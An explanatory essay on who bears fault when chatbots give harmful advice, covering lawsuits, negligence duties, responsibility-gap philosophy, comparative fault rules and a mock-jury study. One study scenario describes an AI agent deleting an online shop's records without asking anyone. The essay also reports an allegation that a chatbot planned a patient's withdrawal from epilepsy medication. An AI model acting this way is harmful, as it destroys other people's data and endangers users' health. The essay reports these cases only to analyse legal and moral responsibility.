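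The referrals to support are relevant because they show that OpenAI had safeguards, and a court can examine whether those were adequate. The breach of the terms is a much weaker defence. Teenagers and people in distress often break rules, especially rules in a contract they may never have read. A developer that knows such people use its product has to plan for them, as the makers of furniture polish had to plan for small children.

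No ruling on that defence is known. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco.

An October 2026 lawsuit may be more informative about ordinary reliance on a chatbot's advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking her medication and that she died as a result. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the claims include product liability and that no court has tested the allegations.

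### How far should developers' duties go?

Jane Bambauer, a law professor, doubts that developers should generally owe users a duty of care for what chatbots tell them. Without a duty there can be no negligence, however bad the advice. *Negligent AI Speech*, the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' summary of Bambauer's 2023 essay, says the duty depends on the relationship between speaker and listener. Strangers have little reason to trust each other's health advice, so people who act on a stranger's bad advice can seldom sue. A specialised medical or legal AI might owe duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. For other systems, Bambauer thinks courts should start by treating AI output like search results or mass media.

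American courts have protected mass media. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a guidebook identified as safe. MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that the appeals court would not hold the publisher liable because the threat of lawsuits could discourage people from sharing ideas.

A chatbot is less like a book when it answers a question about the mushroom in someone's hand, because it is telling a particular person what to do, as an adviser would. The *Winter* judges also distinguished books from technical tools such as aeronautical charts, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product. Bambauer's presumption suits a chatbot that summarises a debate about mushroom farming much better than one that tells somebody what is safe to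 eat.

Developers may also argue that the American constitution protects chatbot output as speech. An article in Lawfare argues that it probably does, mainly because users have rights to receive information and to speak, although the protection is not absolute. Salib (2024) disagrees, arguing that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model generates text. Bambauer reports in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed and declined at that stage to treat the output as speech.

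Free speech is a serious objection to making developers liable for any statement that turns out to be false. It is a much weaker objection to requiring them to look up citations, because users who want to read about the law gain nothing from invented cases.

Developers of general-purpose tools can foresee types of failure without foreseeing everything people will do with the tools. The UK Taskforce thinks these developers are less exposed to liability because they can't foresee every use, but Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, notes that American claimants can point to widely recognised risks such as hallucination and overreliance. For example, a developer surely knows that people ask chatbots about medicines, even if it may never have thought about a particular one.

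Liability could also make useful products worse. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh warns that unpredictable lawsuits might lead companies to restrict their chatbots too much. People who cannot get help elsewhere would lose the most, as with New York's bill on professional advice. This risk is a good reason not to make developers pay for every error, but it does not justify excusing them from displaying a source or asking where the user lives, because those precautions leave the answer available.

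In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh observes that the law does not exempt makers of driverless cars from liability in order to promote innovation, but he considers an argument for limiting liability for careless design to physical injury and property damage. The EU's directive has a similar limit, which restricts developers' liability but excludes people who lose a home or their savings.

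Finally, users know their own purposes better than developers do. A question about eviction deadlines might come from a tenant or a novelist, and only the tenant will lose anything if the answer is wrong. It is fair to expect users to mention a purpose that the developer could not guess. But a tenant who writes that her landlord has told her to leave has already made her purpose clear. She doesn't know that the answer depends on which part of the UK she lives in, and the developer can build a chatbot that asks.

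## Can a harm be nobody's fault?

Some harms from AI are nobody's fault, because everyone involved took reasonable care and the system still went wrong. When it still seems that somebody ought to be responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Chatbot errors fit this idea less well than they seem to, since developers can know in advance what kinds of mistakes their products make. Users know much less, and whether a user deserves blame depends on what they had a fair chance to learn.

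### The argument for a gap

Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people already know how to assign responsibility for ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

Fault is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning while it is in use. Matthias imagined lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great expense. Nobody pressed the wrong button, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lifts would learn.

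*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. In its example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and they cannot control a system that makes its own choices, any more than parents can control their adult children. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

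Combined, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, and knew or should have known what might happen.
2. The people who build and use a learning system may be unable to control or predict what it does in a particular case.
3. So some of the harms it causes will leave no human who deserves blame.
4. The system does not deserve blame either, because it is not a moral agent.
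5. For some harms, therefore, nobody deserves blame, although it seems that somebody should.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines, so morality and law would have to adapt. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he took a more political view, saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

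### Errors that are predictable in kind

Step 2 is the weak point when the machine is a chatbot. Matthias's lifts kept learning after the manufacturer handed them over. The model behind a chatbot usually stays the same between updates, so the developer can test the same model that people will use, though some products save notes about each user. The developer still cannot predict every answer, but can discover that the model sometimes gives English housing rules to people in Wales.

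Sparrow's comparison with artillery fits this kind of error. An officer who orders long-range shelling cannot say which shells will miss but accepts that some may, and remains responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow thought the comparison would not hold for weapons that really choose their own targets. A chatbot that mixes up two countries' laws has not chosen anything in that sense, so its developer is more like the artillery officer.

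The number of questions also affects what each party can foresee. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers two million questions about eviction deadlines in a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Its developer can expect about 2,000 wrong answers and can be almost certain that somebody will get one. A tenant who asks ten such questions has about a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, so she can reasonably think that it won't happen to her.

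Matthias thought statistics of this sort did not settle who is responsible, because a system that performs well on average can still fail in a particular case. That is true, but a developer can deserve blame for the tenant's wrong deadline without having foreseen it, if the developer knew about the pattern, had a reasonable way to reduce it and did nothing.

If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the remaining errors may be nobody's fault, but that alone does not make them a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a driver whose wheel comes off although she drives responsibly and has the car checked regularly. She is blameless, and most people would call it an accident. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, therefore defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories assign and the amount that, according to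 robust intuitions, someone should bear. The tenant's wrong deadline is harder to dismiss as an accident than the driver's wheel, because a company released the chatbot expecting it to give some wrong answers like this.

Human checking cannot always solve the problem. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would be pointless, because the program is meant to make up for the lack of one. Many people similarly ask chatbots about the law because they don't have a lawyer to ask.

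### When ignorance is a fault

Step 1 of the argument requires knowledge as well as control. Philosophers call the knowledge requirement the epistemic condition. In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, this condition covers what a person should know or could reasonably be expected to know, so ignorance is not always an excuse.

Culpable ignorance is ignorance for which a person is to blame. The philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who neglects to read a medical journal and later blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, a danger the journal had reported. As *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* notes, Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an act that culpably limits what a person is in a position to know.

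Philosophers disagree about what makes ignorance culpable. Imagine two volunteers, Gwen and Tom, who write newsletters for different branches of an animal charity. Each asks a chatbot whether lilies are safe in a house with cats. The chatbot says they are safe, citing a veterinary study, and both volunteers print the advice with the reference. But lilies are deadly to cats, and the study does not exist. At each branch, a reader buys lilies, which kill their cat. Gwen has never learned that chatbots invent sources, while Tom knows this but did not look up the study.

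Michael Zimmerman, in 1997, and Gideon Rosen, in 2003, argued that blame must trace back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. People who act out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which requires an earlier failure to find something out. But that failure may also have come from ignorance, in which case they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too. Rosen thought moments of knowing wrongdoing were so hard to identify that we can rarely be confident anyone deserves blame.

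On this view, Gwen is probably blameless. She would be to blame if she had once thought "I ought to find out how reliable this is" and decided not to bother. If she saw the notice under the chat box and never gave it a thought, she never made that decision.

If Tom thought he ought to look up the study and watched football instead, he is to blame. But he may have known that chatbots invent sources and still not believed he needed to check this one, perhaps because it looked genuine to him or because he thought newer chatbots no longer had the problem. To blame him then, Rosen and Zimmerman would have to find an earlier occasion when he knowingly failed to do what he should, and there might not be one.

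William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that blame does not require a knowing failure. People can be blamed for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of a vice such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity. He was writing mainly about mistaken moral beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to mistaken beliefs about chatbots.

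By that standard, Tom is to blame in almost every version, because he knew why a check was needed and could have done it in two minutes. Whether Gwen is to blame depends on her opportunities to learn. If she had used chatbots every day for two years and laughed off a friend's warning, her ignorance was partly her fault. If this was her first week and she had read only that AI can make mistakes, she might reasonably have expected an outdated figure but not a made-up study.

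FitzPatrick's view is more convincing, because the alternative oddly blames a volunteer who worries about checking but gives in to the temptation not to, and excuses one who never cares enough to wonder. But blame then depends on what "reasonably" means. FitzPatrick ties it to the person's own abilities and opportunities, whereas negligence law makes few allowances for adults who are slow or inexperienced. A court can therefore find a person careless for failing to meet a standard even when they do not deserve moral blame for it. Rosen's doubts are still a good reason to hesitate before blaming someone, since people who mock a stranger online for trusting a chatbot seldom know what the stranger had been told.

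*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies the idea of culpable ignorance too broadly. Doctors who use an AI system they cannot inspect lose some insight into how it reaches its diagnoses, while doctors who refuse it are left with ordinary human error and bias. The paper concludes that doctors will be culpably ignorant of something whatever they choose. But if every option leaves people ignorant of something, they cannot deserve blame merely for that, though they can deserve it for choosing the worse option when they could have known which it was.

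### Is there really a gap?

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon report several replies to the argument. Some philosophers think the usual conditions for responsibility are met after all, some treat these harms as accidents, and others want to change the conditions.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI produces too much responsibility, not too little. The argument starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not prevent it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who helped cause a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not they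 were careless.

When AI goes wrong, many people can meet those conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. But victims cannot practically demand an answer from every engineer, tester, regulator and user, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

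Kiener's idea explains well what Gwen owes. Even if she is blameless, she should apologise to the cat's owner and explain what happened. She might fairly say "I did my best", but Tom could not honestly say so. If the tenant in Cardiff harmed only herself, she has nobody to answer to.

But showing that people are answerable does not show that anyone is to blame, so it leaves much of the original argument unrefuted. Kiener responds that if people had a fair and workable way to make each other answer for harm, it is unclear what blame would add, although blame may still be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. This response depends on somebody giving the answers. A driver can visit the child's parents, but a tenant who wants to know why a chatbot gave her the wrong date may never reach anyone who can tell her.

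Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. According to Vallor and Vierkant's *Find the Gap* (2024), he compares AI systems with dogs that bite. A dog is not a responsible agent and its behaviour is hard to predict, but people still hold somebody accountable for it. They can also demand that AI systems do better in future. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to the dog's owner. Like the owner, a chatbot's developer trained it, can restrain it and can retrain it after an incident, while the user is more like a visitor who strokes the dog.

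Vallor and Vierkant themselves think that knowledge and control are a "red herring". People often don't know why they acted as they did and have less control over their behaviour than they imagine, but we still hold them responsible. A doctor who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why is still responsible for missing it. They think the difference between people and AI systems is vulnerability. The doctor has to face the patient, may feel ashamed and could lose her reputation. An AI system feels nothing, and so many people had a small part in building it that usually none of them has to face the person it harmed. This matters because, in their view, blame and other reactions work partly by making people more responsible in future.

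Two other papers also locate the problem in human organisations. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it reduces to the older problems of "many hands", where many people each contribute a little, and of collective agency. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a gap with two more precise ones, the misalignment of control and the difficulty of identifying who is responsible. In a large company, for example, somebody may have been careless but no outsider can tell who.

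Vallor and Vierkant describe the tenant's position well. She can click a thumbs-down, but nobody who built the chatbot will have to answer to her in person. Companies are vulnerable to lawsuits and lost customers, though a fine may not satisfy the victims of a grave harm. But the red herring argument is about what makes AI different, so it does not make knowledge irrelevant to blaming users. Telling a user "you should have known" is unfair if the user had no realistic way of knowing.

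### Who stands behind a chatbot's words?

Matthias's lifts and Sparrow's aircraft caused harm by what they did, whereas a chatbot usually causes harm through a statement that somebody believes. A woman who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday commits herself to that being true, and owes the friend an apology or an excuse if the bank is closed. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that people cannot help treating a chatbot's statements and promises as commitments too, although the chatbot does not seem capable of being accountable and nobody else seems to be accountable either. This would leave a responsibility gap even if Tigard were right about self-driving cars.

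According to Löhr, we can either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. Löhr prefers the second option, but it would be of little use to someone who has lost money. The Chinese chatbot that offered Liang 100,000 yuan if it was wrong could not have paid him, and the court did not make its developer pay.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can make assertions. They compare AI output to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be reliable, but it cannot vouch for what it says. On their view, AI output gives people a reason to believe something only if a human vouches for it. That person need not know how the machine works, since a good track record may be enough. They also warn that it may be unjust to make people answer for output they cannot verify.

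This is why it matters morally whether a user passes an answer on. The tenant only believed what she read, whereas Gwen and Tom published it, so their readers took the word of a volunteer they had reason to trust. "The chatbot said so" explains the mistake but does not justify the advice. Air Canada similarly vouched for its chatbot by putting it on the company's website.

### Less credit, full blame

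In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that generative AI affects credit and blame differently. People who use it to produce something good deserve less credit than if they had done the work themselves, because credit depends largely on skill and effort. If the result is harmful, they may still deserve full blame, because being careless takes no skill or effort. Tom could have taken little credit for the chatbot's text if his newsletter had won a prize, but he alone decided not to check the study.

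It can be fair to give users little credit for an AI's good work but full blame for its errors. A host who hires a caterer gets little praise for the cooking, but deserves full blame for knowingly serving prawns that have been in the sun all afternoon. Blaming users is unfair when they had no reasonable way to catch the error, just as a host who served bad prawns that looked and smelled fresh would deserve sympathy.

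People who use AI because they lack a skill are the most exposed to this unfairness. A tenant whose chatbot writes an excellent letter to her landlord gets little credit for it. If the letter misstates a statute, critics may blame her as though she knew the law, even though she used the chatbot because she didn't.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator for the failure of a complex system that the operator barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a valve had stuck open while a light in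 the control room suggested it was closed.

Fault can be hard to judge in real cases. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the woman in the driver's seat, whose job was to monitor the car, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Löhr notes that she was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, but they found that she had been looking at her phone. She may have taken more than her share of the blame, but she was partly at fault.

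The idea best fits people who operate machines at work, because their employer tells them to supervise the machine and can blame them if it causes harm. Sparrow worried that officers might be punished just as unjustly for what their autonomous weapons did.

Ordinary users are in a different position because nobody orders them to use a chatbot, and they are often the ones who get hurt. If a man takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, he is the person with the complaint, so he is not absorbing anyone else's anger at the company. Blaming him can still protect the company, since he may not complain if everyone tells him he should have known better. Terms of service that make users solely responsible for the output have a similar effect.

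Elish's description fits users better when they pass a chatbot's error on to other people and could have done little to prevent it. Gwen comes close to fitting it if she had no chance to learn that chatbots invent sources. Tom does not fit it, because he knew why he should check and could easily have done so. If we excused him too, we would have to excuse almost every careless user.

AI agents may put far more people in the position of operators. Suppose a woman who rents out a few flats asks an agent to sort out her accounts, and it requests her approval 60 times in one evening. She approves every step, including a message that demands rent her tenants have already paid. The record will show that she was in charge. But few people would read the 60th request as carefully as the first, and the developer decided how often the agent would ask.

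### Blame, prevention and compensation

Responsibility gaps look more alarming when people treat three kinds of responsibility as one. A person can deserve blame for what they did, have a duty to prevent future harm, or owe compensation for a loss, and each is possible without the others. Matthias mostly discussed moral responsibility and legal liability together.

| | Deserves blame? | What they should do next | Should they help with the vet's bill? |
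|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen | Little or none, unless she had ignored warnings | Print a correction and look up every source in future | Perhaps, because the reader relied on her advice |
| Tom | Yes | The same | Yes |
| The developer | Yes, if it neglected a reasonable precaution | Make the chatbot look up the studies it cites | Arguably, because it knowingly took the risk for profit |

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, lists purposes that philosophers have suggested for blame, including deterring bad behaviour, teaching people to respond to moral reasons and protesting against wrongs. Blaming a tenant who has lost her home would serve none of these purposes well, because she has not wronged anybody and already has good reason to be more careful. Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI, but does not think that they are unique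 to AI or that AI itself causes them. Gogoshin also thinks they matter less than others suppose, because our habits of blaming are flawed and we can pursue their benefits in other ways.

The duty to prevent future harm also makes many gaps temporary. Suppose a new model confuses two medicines with similar names, and nobody could have predicted it. The first patient's illness may be nobody's fault. But once a pharmacist has reported the error to the developer, the developer will be to blame for the tenth patient's illness if it has done nothing. The same applies to users on a smaller scale. If Gwen prints a second invented study a month after the cat's death, she will be as much to blame as Tom.

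People can be compensated for a harm even when nobody is at fault. Vaccine makers know that a very small number of people will have a serious reaction, but they cannot predict who. Nobody deserves blame if the vaccine is worth that risk, but Britain and the United States have schemes that compensate some of the people harmed without requiring them to prove fault. Matthias also mentioned taxes and insurance as ways for society to spread the cost of accidents.

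For harms that do fall into a gap, Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, proposes calling on a particular person to address the harm only if there are reasons to choose that person and no other way to achieve the same good. A compensation fund could be another way to help people who lose a home or their health because of a chatbot's answer. It would help the tenant in Cardiff without anyone having to decide whether she or the developer was more careless. Somebody would still have to decide who pays into the fund, and she would have to prove that she lost her home because of the wrong deadline rather than unpaid rent.

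## How should fault be divided between users and developers?

Developers should usually bear more of the fault when one change to their product would have prevented an error that users were unlikely to notice. Users should bear more when they knew of a specific danger, or when only they knew how much was at stake. Compensation also depends on local law. With the same division of fault, an injured person can receive $90,000 in one jurisdiction and nothing in another.

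### From shares of fault to money

Suppose a landscaper asks a chatbot whether he can safely burn off weeds beside a client's barn in dry weather, and the chatbot confidently says yes. The barn burns down, causing a $100,000 loss. A jury puts 70% of the fault on the landscaper, 20% on the chatbot's developer and 10% on the client, who had stacked petrol cans against the wall.

Under comparative negligence, which most American states use in some form, the client loses only her own share and can recover $90,000. English courts reduce compensation in the same way but call it contributory negligence. In the United States, that name usually refers to an older rule under which any fault by the claimant bars the claim. Maryland still applies the older rule. In a 2013 case there, a volunteer coach grabbed the crossbar of an unanchored soccer goal, which fell and crushed his face. The jury found that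 both he and the soccer association had been careless, so he received nothing.

Many states have chosen a compromise that reduces a claimant's compensation by their share of the fault and denies it entirely once that share reaches a set threshold. With a 50% bar, for example, a claimant who is 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $51,000, and one who is 50% at fault recovers nothing.

The law must also settle what happens if the landscaper has no money. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays $20,000 and the client goes without the rest. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $90,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover the landscaper's share from him. Some states allow this only against a defendant who bears most of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*,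 explain these rules with a loss of the same size. For the barn, they give the following results:

| The client's own fault | The defendants' liability | What she gets if the landscaper cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces her compensation | Joint and several | $90,000 |
| Reduces her compensation | Several | $20,000 |
| Reduces her compensation | Joint and several only above 50% fault | $20,000 |
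| Bars her claim | Any | $0 |

An ordinary user who relies on a chatbot is often in the position of both the landscaper and the client. If a court held a developer liable to the tenant in Cardiff but put 40% of the fault on her for failing to make one phone call, she would lose 40% of her compensation. Under the old American rule, she would lose all of it.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will divide fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases. It covers important decisions, such as whom to hire, that automated software has materially influenced. Each company will be liable according to its relative fault, and the law creates no new joint liability. A developer will be liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay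 for its own discrimination.

The Colorado law also gives courts no new power to assign part of the fault to the person bringing the claim. That makes sense for a rejected job applicant, who neither chose the software nor saw its output. Ignoring the claimant's own fault is harder to justify when they chose to ask a chatbot and acted on its answer.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

People who divide up fault may want to give some of it to the AI, which cannot pay anyone. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that share when the law takes the AI out of the calculation. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

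- A fan fakes an influencer's voice with AI and other software. A scammer uses one of the recordings to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. He ignores the plan's warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
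- An AI agent deletes an online shop's records while fixing a neighbour's website on a server that the two businesses share.

The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault if it had not taken reasonable care, if reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm, and if that sort of harm was foreseeable. In the first phase, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. In the second phase, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and the participants divided the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, with an on-screen calculator showing who would pay what.

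Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One participant gave 65% of the fault to the AI agent that had deleted the shop's records without asking anyone, and gave the company no separate blame because it had not been directly involved.

In one case, a novelist's publisher had advised him to share his manuscript through view-only links, but he forgot and emailed an editor friend an ordinary file when asking for comments. The editor uploaded it to an AI and told the AI to write the comments. The developer trained its AI on users' uploads unless they opted out, and the editor had not opted out. After excerpts appeared online, the publisher cancelled the novelist's $100,000 book deal.

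Three participants all initially assigned 10% of the fault in this case to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They differed widely in how they reassigned the AI's 15%.

| Participant | Author | Company | Editor | Author's compensation if everyone pays | If the editor cannot pay and liability is several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
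| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

P167 moved the AI's whole share to the company. P099 scaled up the other three shares in proportion, so a 10% share becomes about 12% (10 ÷ 85). P033 raised the author's share by 15 points and the editor's by 10, and cut the company's by 10 even though the AI was the company's product. If each party were liable only for its own share (several liability) and the editor had no money, P033's verdict would leave the author $25,000 worse off than P167's.

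The AI received some fault in 97 of the verdicts that the researchers analysed. In 71 of them, some of that fault moved to the user, the victim or both once the AI was gone. This count treats P099's verdict as a shift too, because it assumes that the company should take the AI's entire share, as an employer answers for an employee. After allowing for proportional scaling, the researchers still found a shift in 26 of 95 verdicts. (They left out two that had put all the fault on the AI.)

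The lower figure is better evidence that people move blame towards individuals, but no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some participants may simply have changed their minds.

P167's verdict on the novel seems the fairest of the three. The editor should not have uploaded a friend's manuscript without asking, and he didn't need to know anything about AI to see that. But to prevent the company from training on the manuscript, he also had to know that it trained on uploads and that a setting could stop this. The company could have asked for his permission first.

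A specific warning seems to have counted heavily against the man with the kidney condition. In the second phase, participants gave him 64% of the fault on average, so he would recover no damages under a 50% bar. But he was harmed by the fasting rather than by the AI's diet, so his case does not isolate the effect of the warning.

Learning the legal rules rarely changed a verdict. Among participants who learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only gradual rules. One participant gave the same reasons as before but lowered the shop owner's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, which raised the award from nothing to $51,000. None of the participants who explained such changes mentioned the money.

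Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone whose careless deployment or use of generative AI contributes to the same harm. Under P033's verdict, the author could then collect $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. The author would still lose the $15,000 that went with the increase in his own share of the fault. Nevada and Oregon already apply joint and several liability to some kinds of pollution, as an exception to their usual rule.

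The proposal is good for victims but risky for ordinary users, because joint liability would apply to them too. If the company had gone bankrupt, an editor who was 5% at fault and owned a house could have to pay everyone's share. Limiting joint liability to companies would protect victims in most cases without exposing users to that risk.

The experiment is a rough guide to real trials. All the participants had a university degree, and each worked from a one-paragraph description, without lawyers or other jurors. In every case, the victim and the AI's user were different people, so the results do not show how a jury would treat someone like the tenant, who would be both.

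### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The mock jurors judged who had been careless. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked instead what society should do about accidents in general. *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (Coleman, 2005) explains that his main aim was to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. That suggests placing the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, a party Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". If that party has to pay for accidents, it will take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

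The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a chatbot that answers two million questions a year about eviction deadlines and gets 2,000 of them wrong. Suppose the developer could prevent 1,600 of those errors by spending $1 million a year to make the chatbot ask where the user lives and test its answers against local law. That is $625 for each error prevented. If users instead spent ten minutes checking each answer, each check would cost $3.33, with their time valued at $20 an hour. If the checks caught half of the errors, catching those 1,000 errors would cost about $6.7 million, or about $6,700 each.

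Commenters on *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argue that a developer has to change a design only once, while every user has to be careful each time they use the product. One of them objects that the victim can often prevent the harm more cheaply, since locking an heirloom in a vault costs less than making a backpack that thieves cannot use. The commenter adds that both sides often have precautions worth taking.

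That is true of the eviction questions. After the developer's fix, one answer in 5,000 is still wrong, and a check that catches half the errors is worth its cost if the user stands to lose more than about $33,000. A tenant who could lose her home should therefore check, and only she knows how much she has at stake unless she tells the chatbot. The least-cost argument supports the developer's fix for everyone and a check by the few people with a great deal to lose, if they have a practical way to make one.

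The cheapest avoider is easy to misidentify. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that courts tend to see the person closest to the injury, such as a doctor or a driver, as the one who could have prevented it. That person often has no control over how the system was trained or where it fails. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across the whole system. The proposal builds on a 1972 article in which Calabresi and Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of preventing it, and to act on the result. In the case of the eviction deadlines, that party is the developer, who can test thousands of answers while a tenant sees only one.

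Coleman's deeper objection is that treating accidents as costs ignores whether anyone did wrong. Elderly people could easily prevent many telephone scams by never answering calls from strangers, but nobody would say that this makes the scams their fault. Similarly, if users could prevent some AI error most easily, that would be a good reason to teach them how, but it would not prove that a user who had never learned this deserved to lose her home.

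### Htin's three duties

*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest by Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, applies the least-cost principle to systems that people are supposed to supervise. Htin argues that laws often require a human supervisor without ensuring that the person can supervise. Like Selbst, Htin points out that a doctor cannot verify a diagnosis based on patterns that no human can see. A doctor in that position risks becoming a moral crumple zone.

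Htin would make deployers design the work around what people can do. For example, a court system that predicts reoffending might require judges to write down their reasoning before they see the score. Deployers would also have to show when the AI was uncertain and train staff to respond when it failed.

Under Htin's proposal, developers would have to prove that their systems were robust. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Htin argues that this burden should fall on developers because building an understandable system once costs much less than having every customer supervise it closely. Developers and deployers would also monitor their systems and report serious failures to a central database. After enough reports of the same failure, developers could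 no longer claim that it was unforeseeable.

The database would help ordinary users most, because they have no other way to find out how often a product fails. The presumption would help them less, because the error in the tenant's answer is easy to explain and so might not count as unexplained harm. A developer could also follow every step of a risk-management standard and still sell a chatbot that never asks where a tenant lives. Htin mostly has professional supervisors in mind and does not say how much care to expect of someone using a chatbot at home.

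### What happens when somebody else pays

If the law always blames either users or developers, the other group can become too careless. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to study this trade-off.

In the model, a developer decides how much to spend on the accuracy of an AI tool. A professional such as a doctor, who cannot observe that decision, pays for the tool, which recommends for or against a risky treatment. She can also pay for a check that sometimes detects a hallucination before she decides whether to go ahead with the treatment.

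If the doctor is liable for harm to patients, she makes every worthwhile check. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because customers who cannot see an improvement will not pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor may check too little because the developer will pay for her mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable can be the better rule only if it leads her to make those worthwhile checks. Once the technology is accurate enough, making the developer liable is always better.

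The model also has an awkward result about careful users. When the developer is liable and nobody checks, a small improvement in accuracy is worth this much to it per unit:

q × H ÷ 2

Here q is the probability that the treatment would be harmful and H the size of the harm. If the doctor's checks catch a share m of hallucinations, the improvement is worth only (1 − m) × q × H ÷ 2. If they catch 80%, the developer gains a fifth as much from making its product more accurate, so better checking by users can lead to a worse product.

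In the model, making the developer liable only to users who have checked the answer leads doctors to check too much, sometimes only to pass the liability on. When the technology becomes so good that nobody bothers to check, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. This is a reason not to free developers from liability whenever a user has failed to verify an answer.

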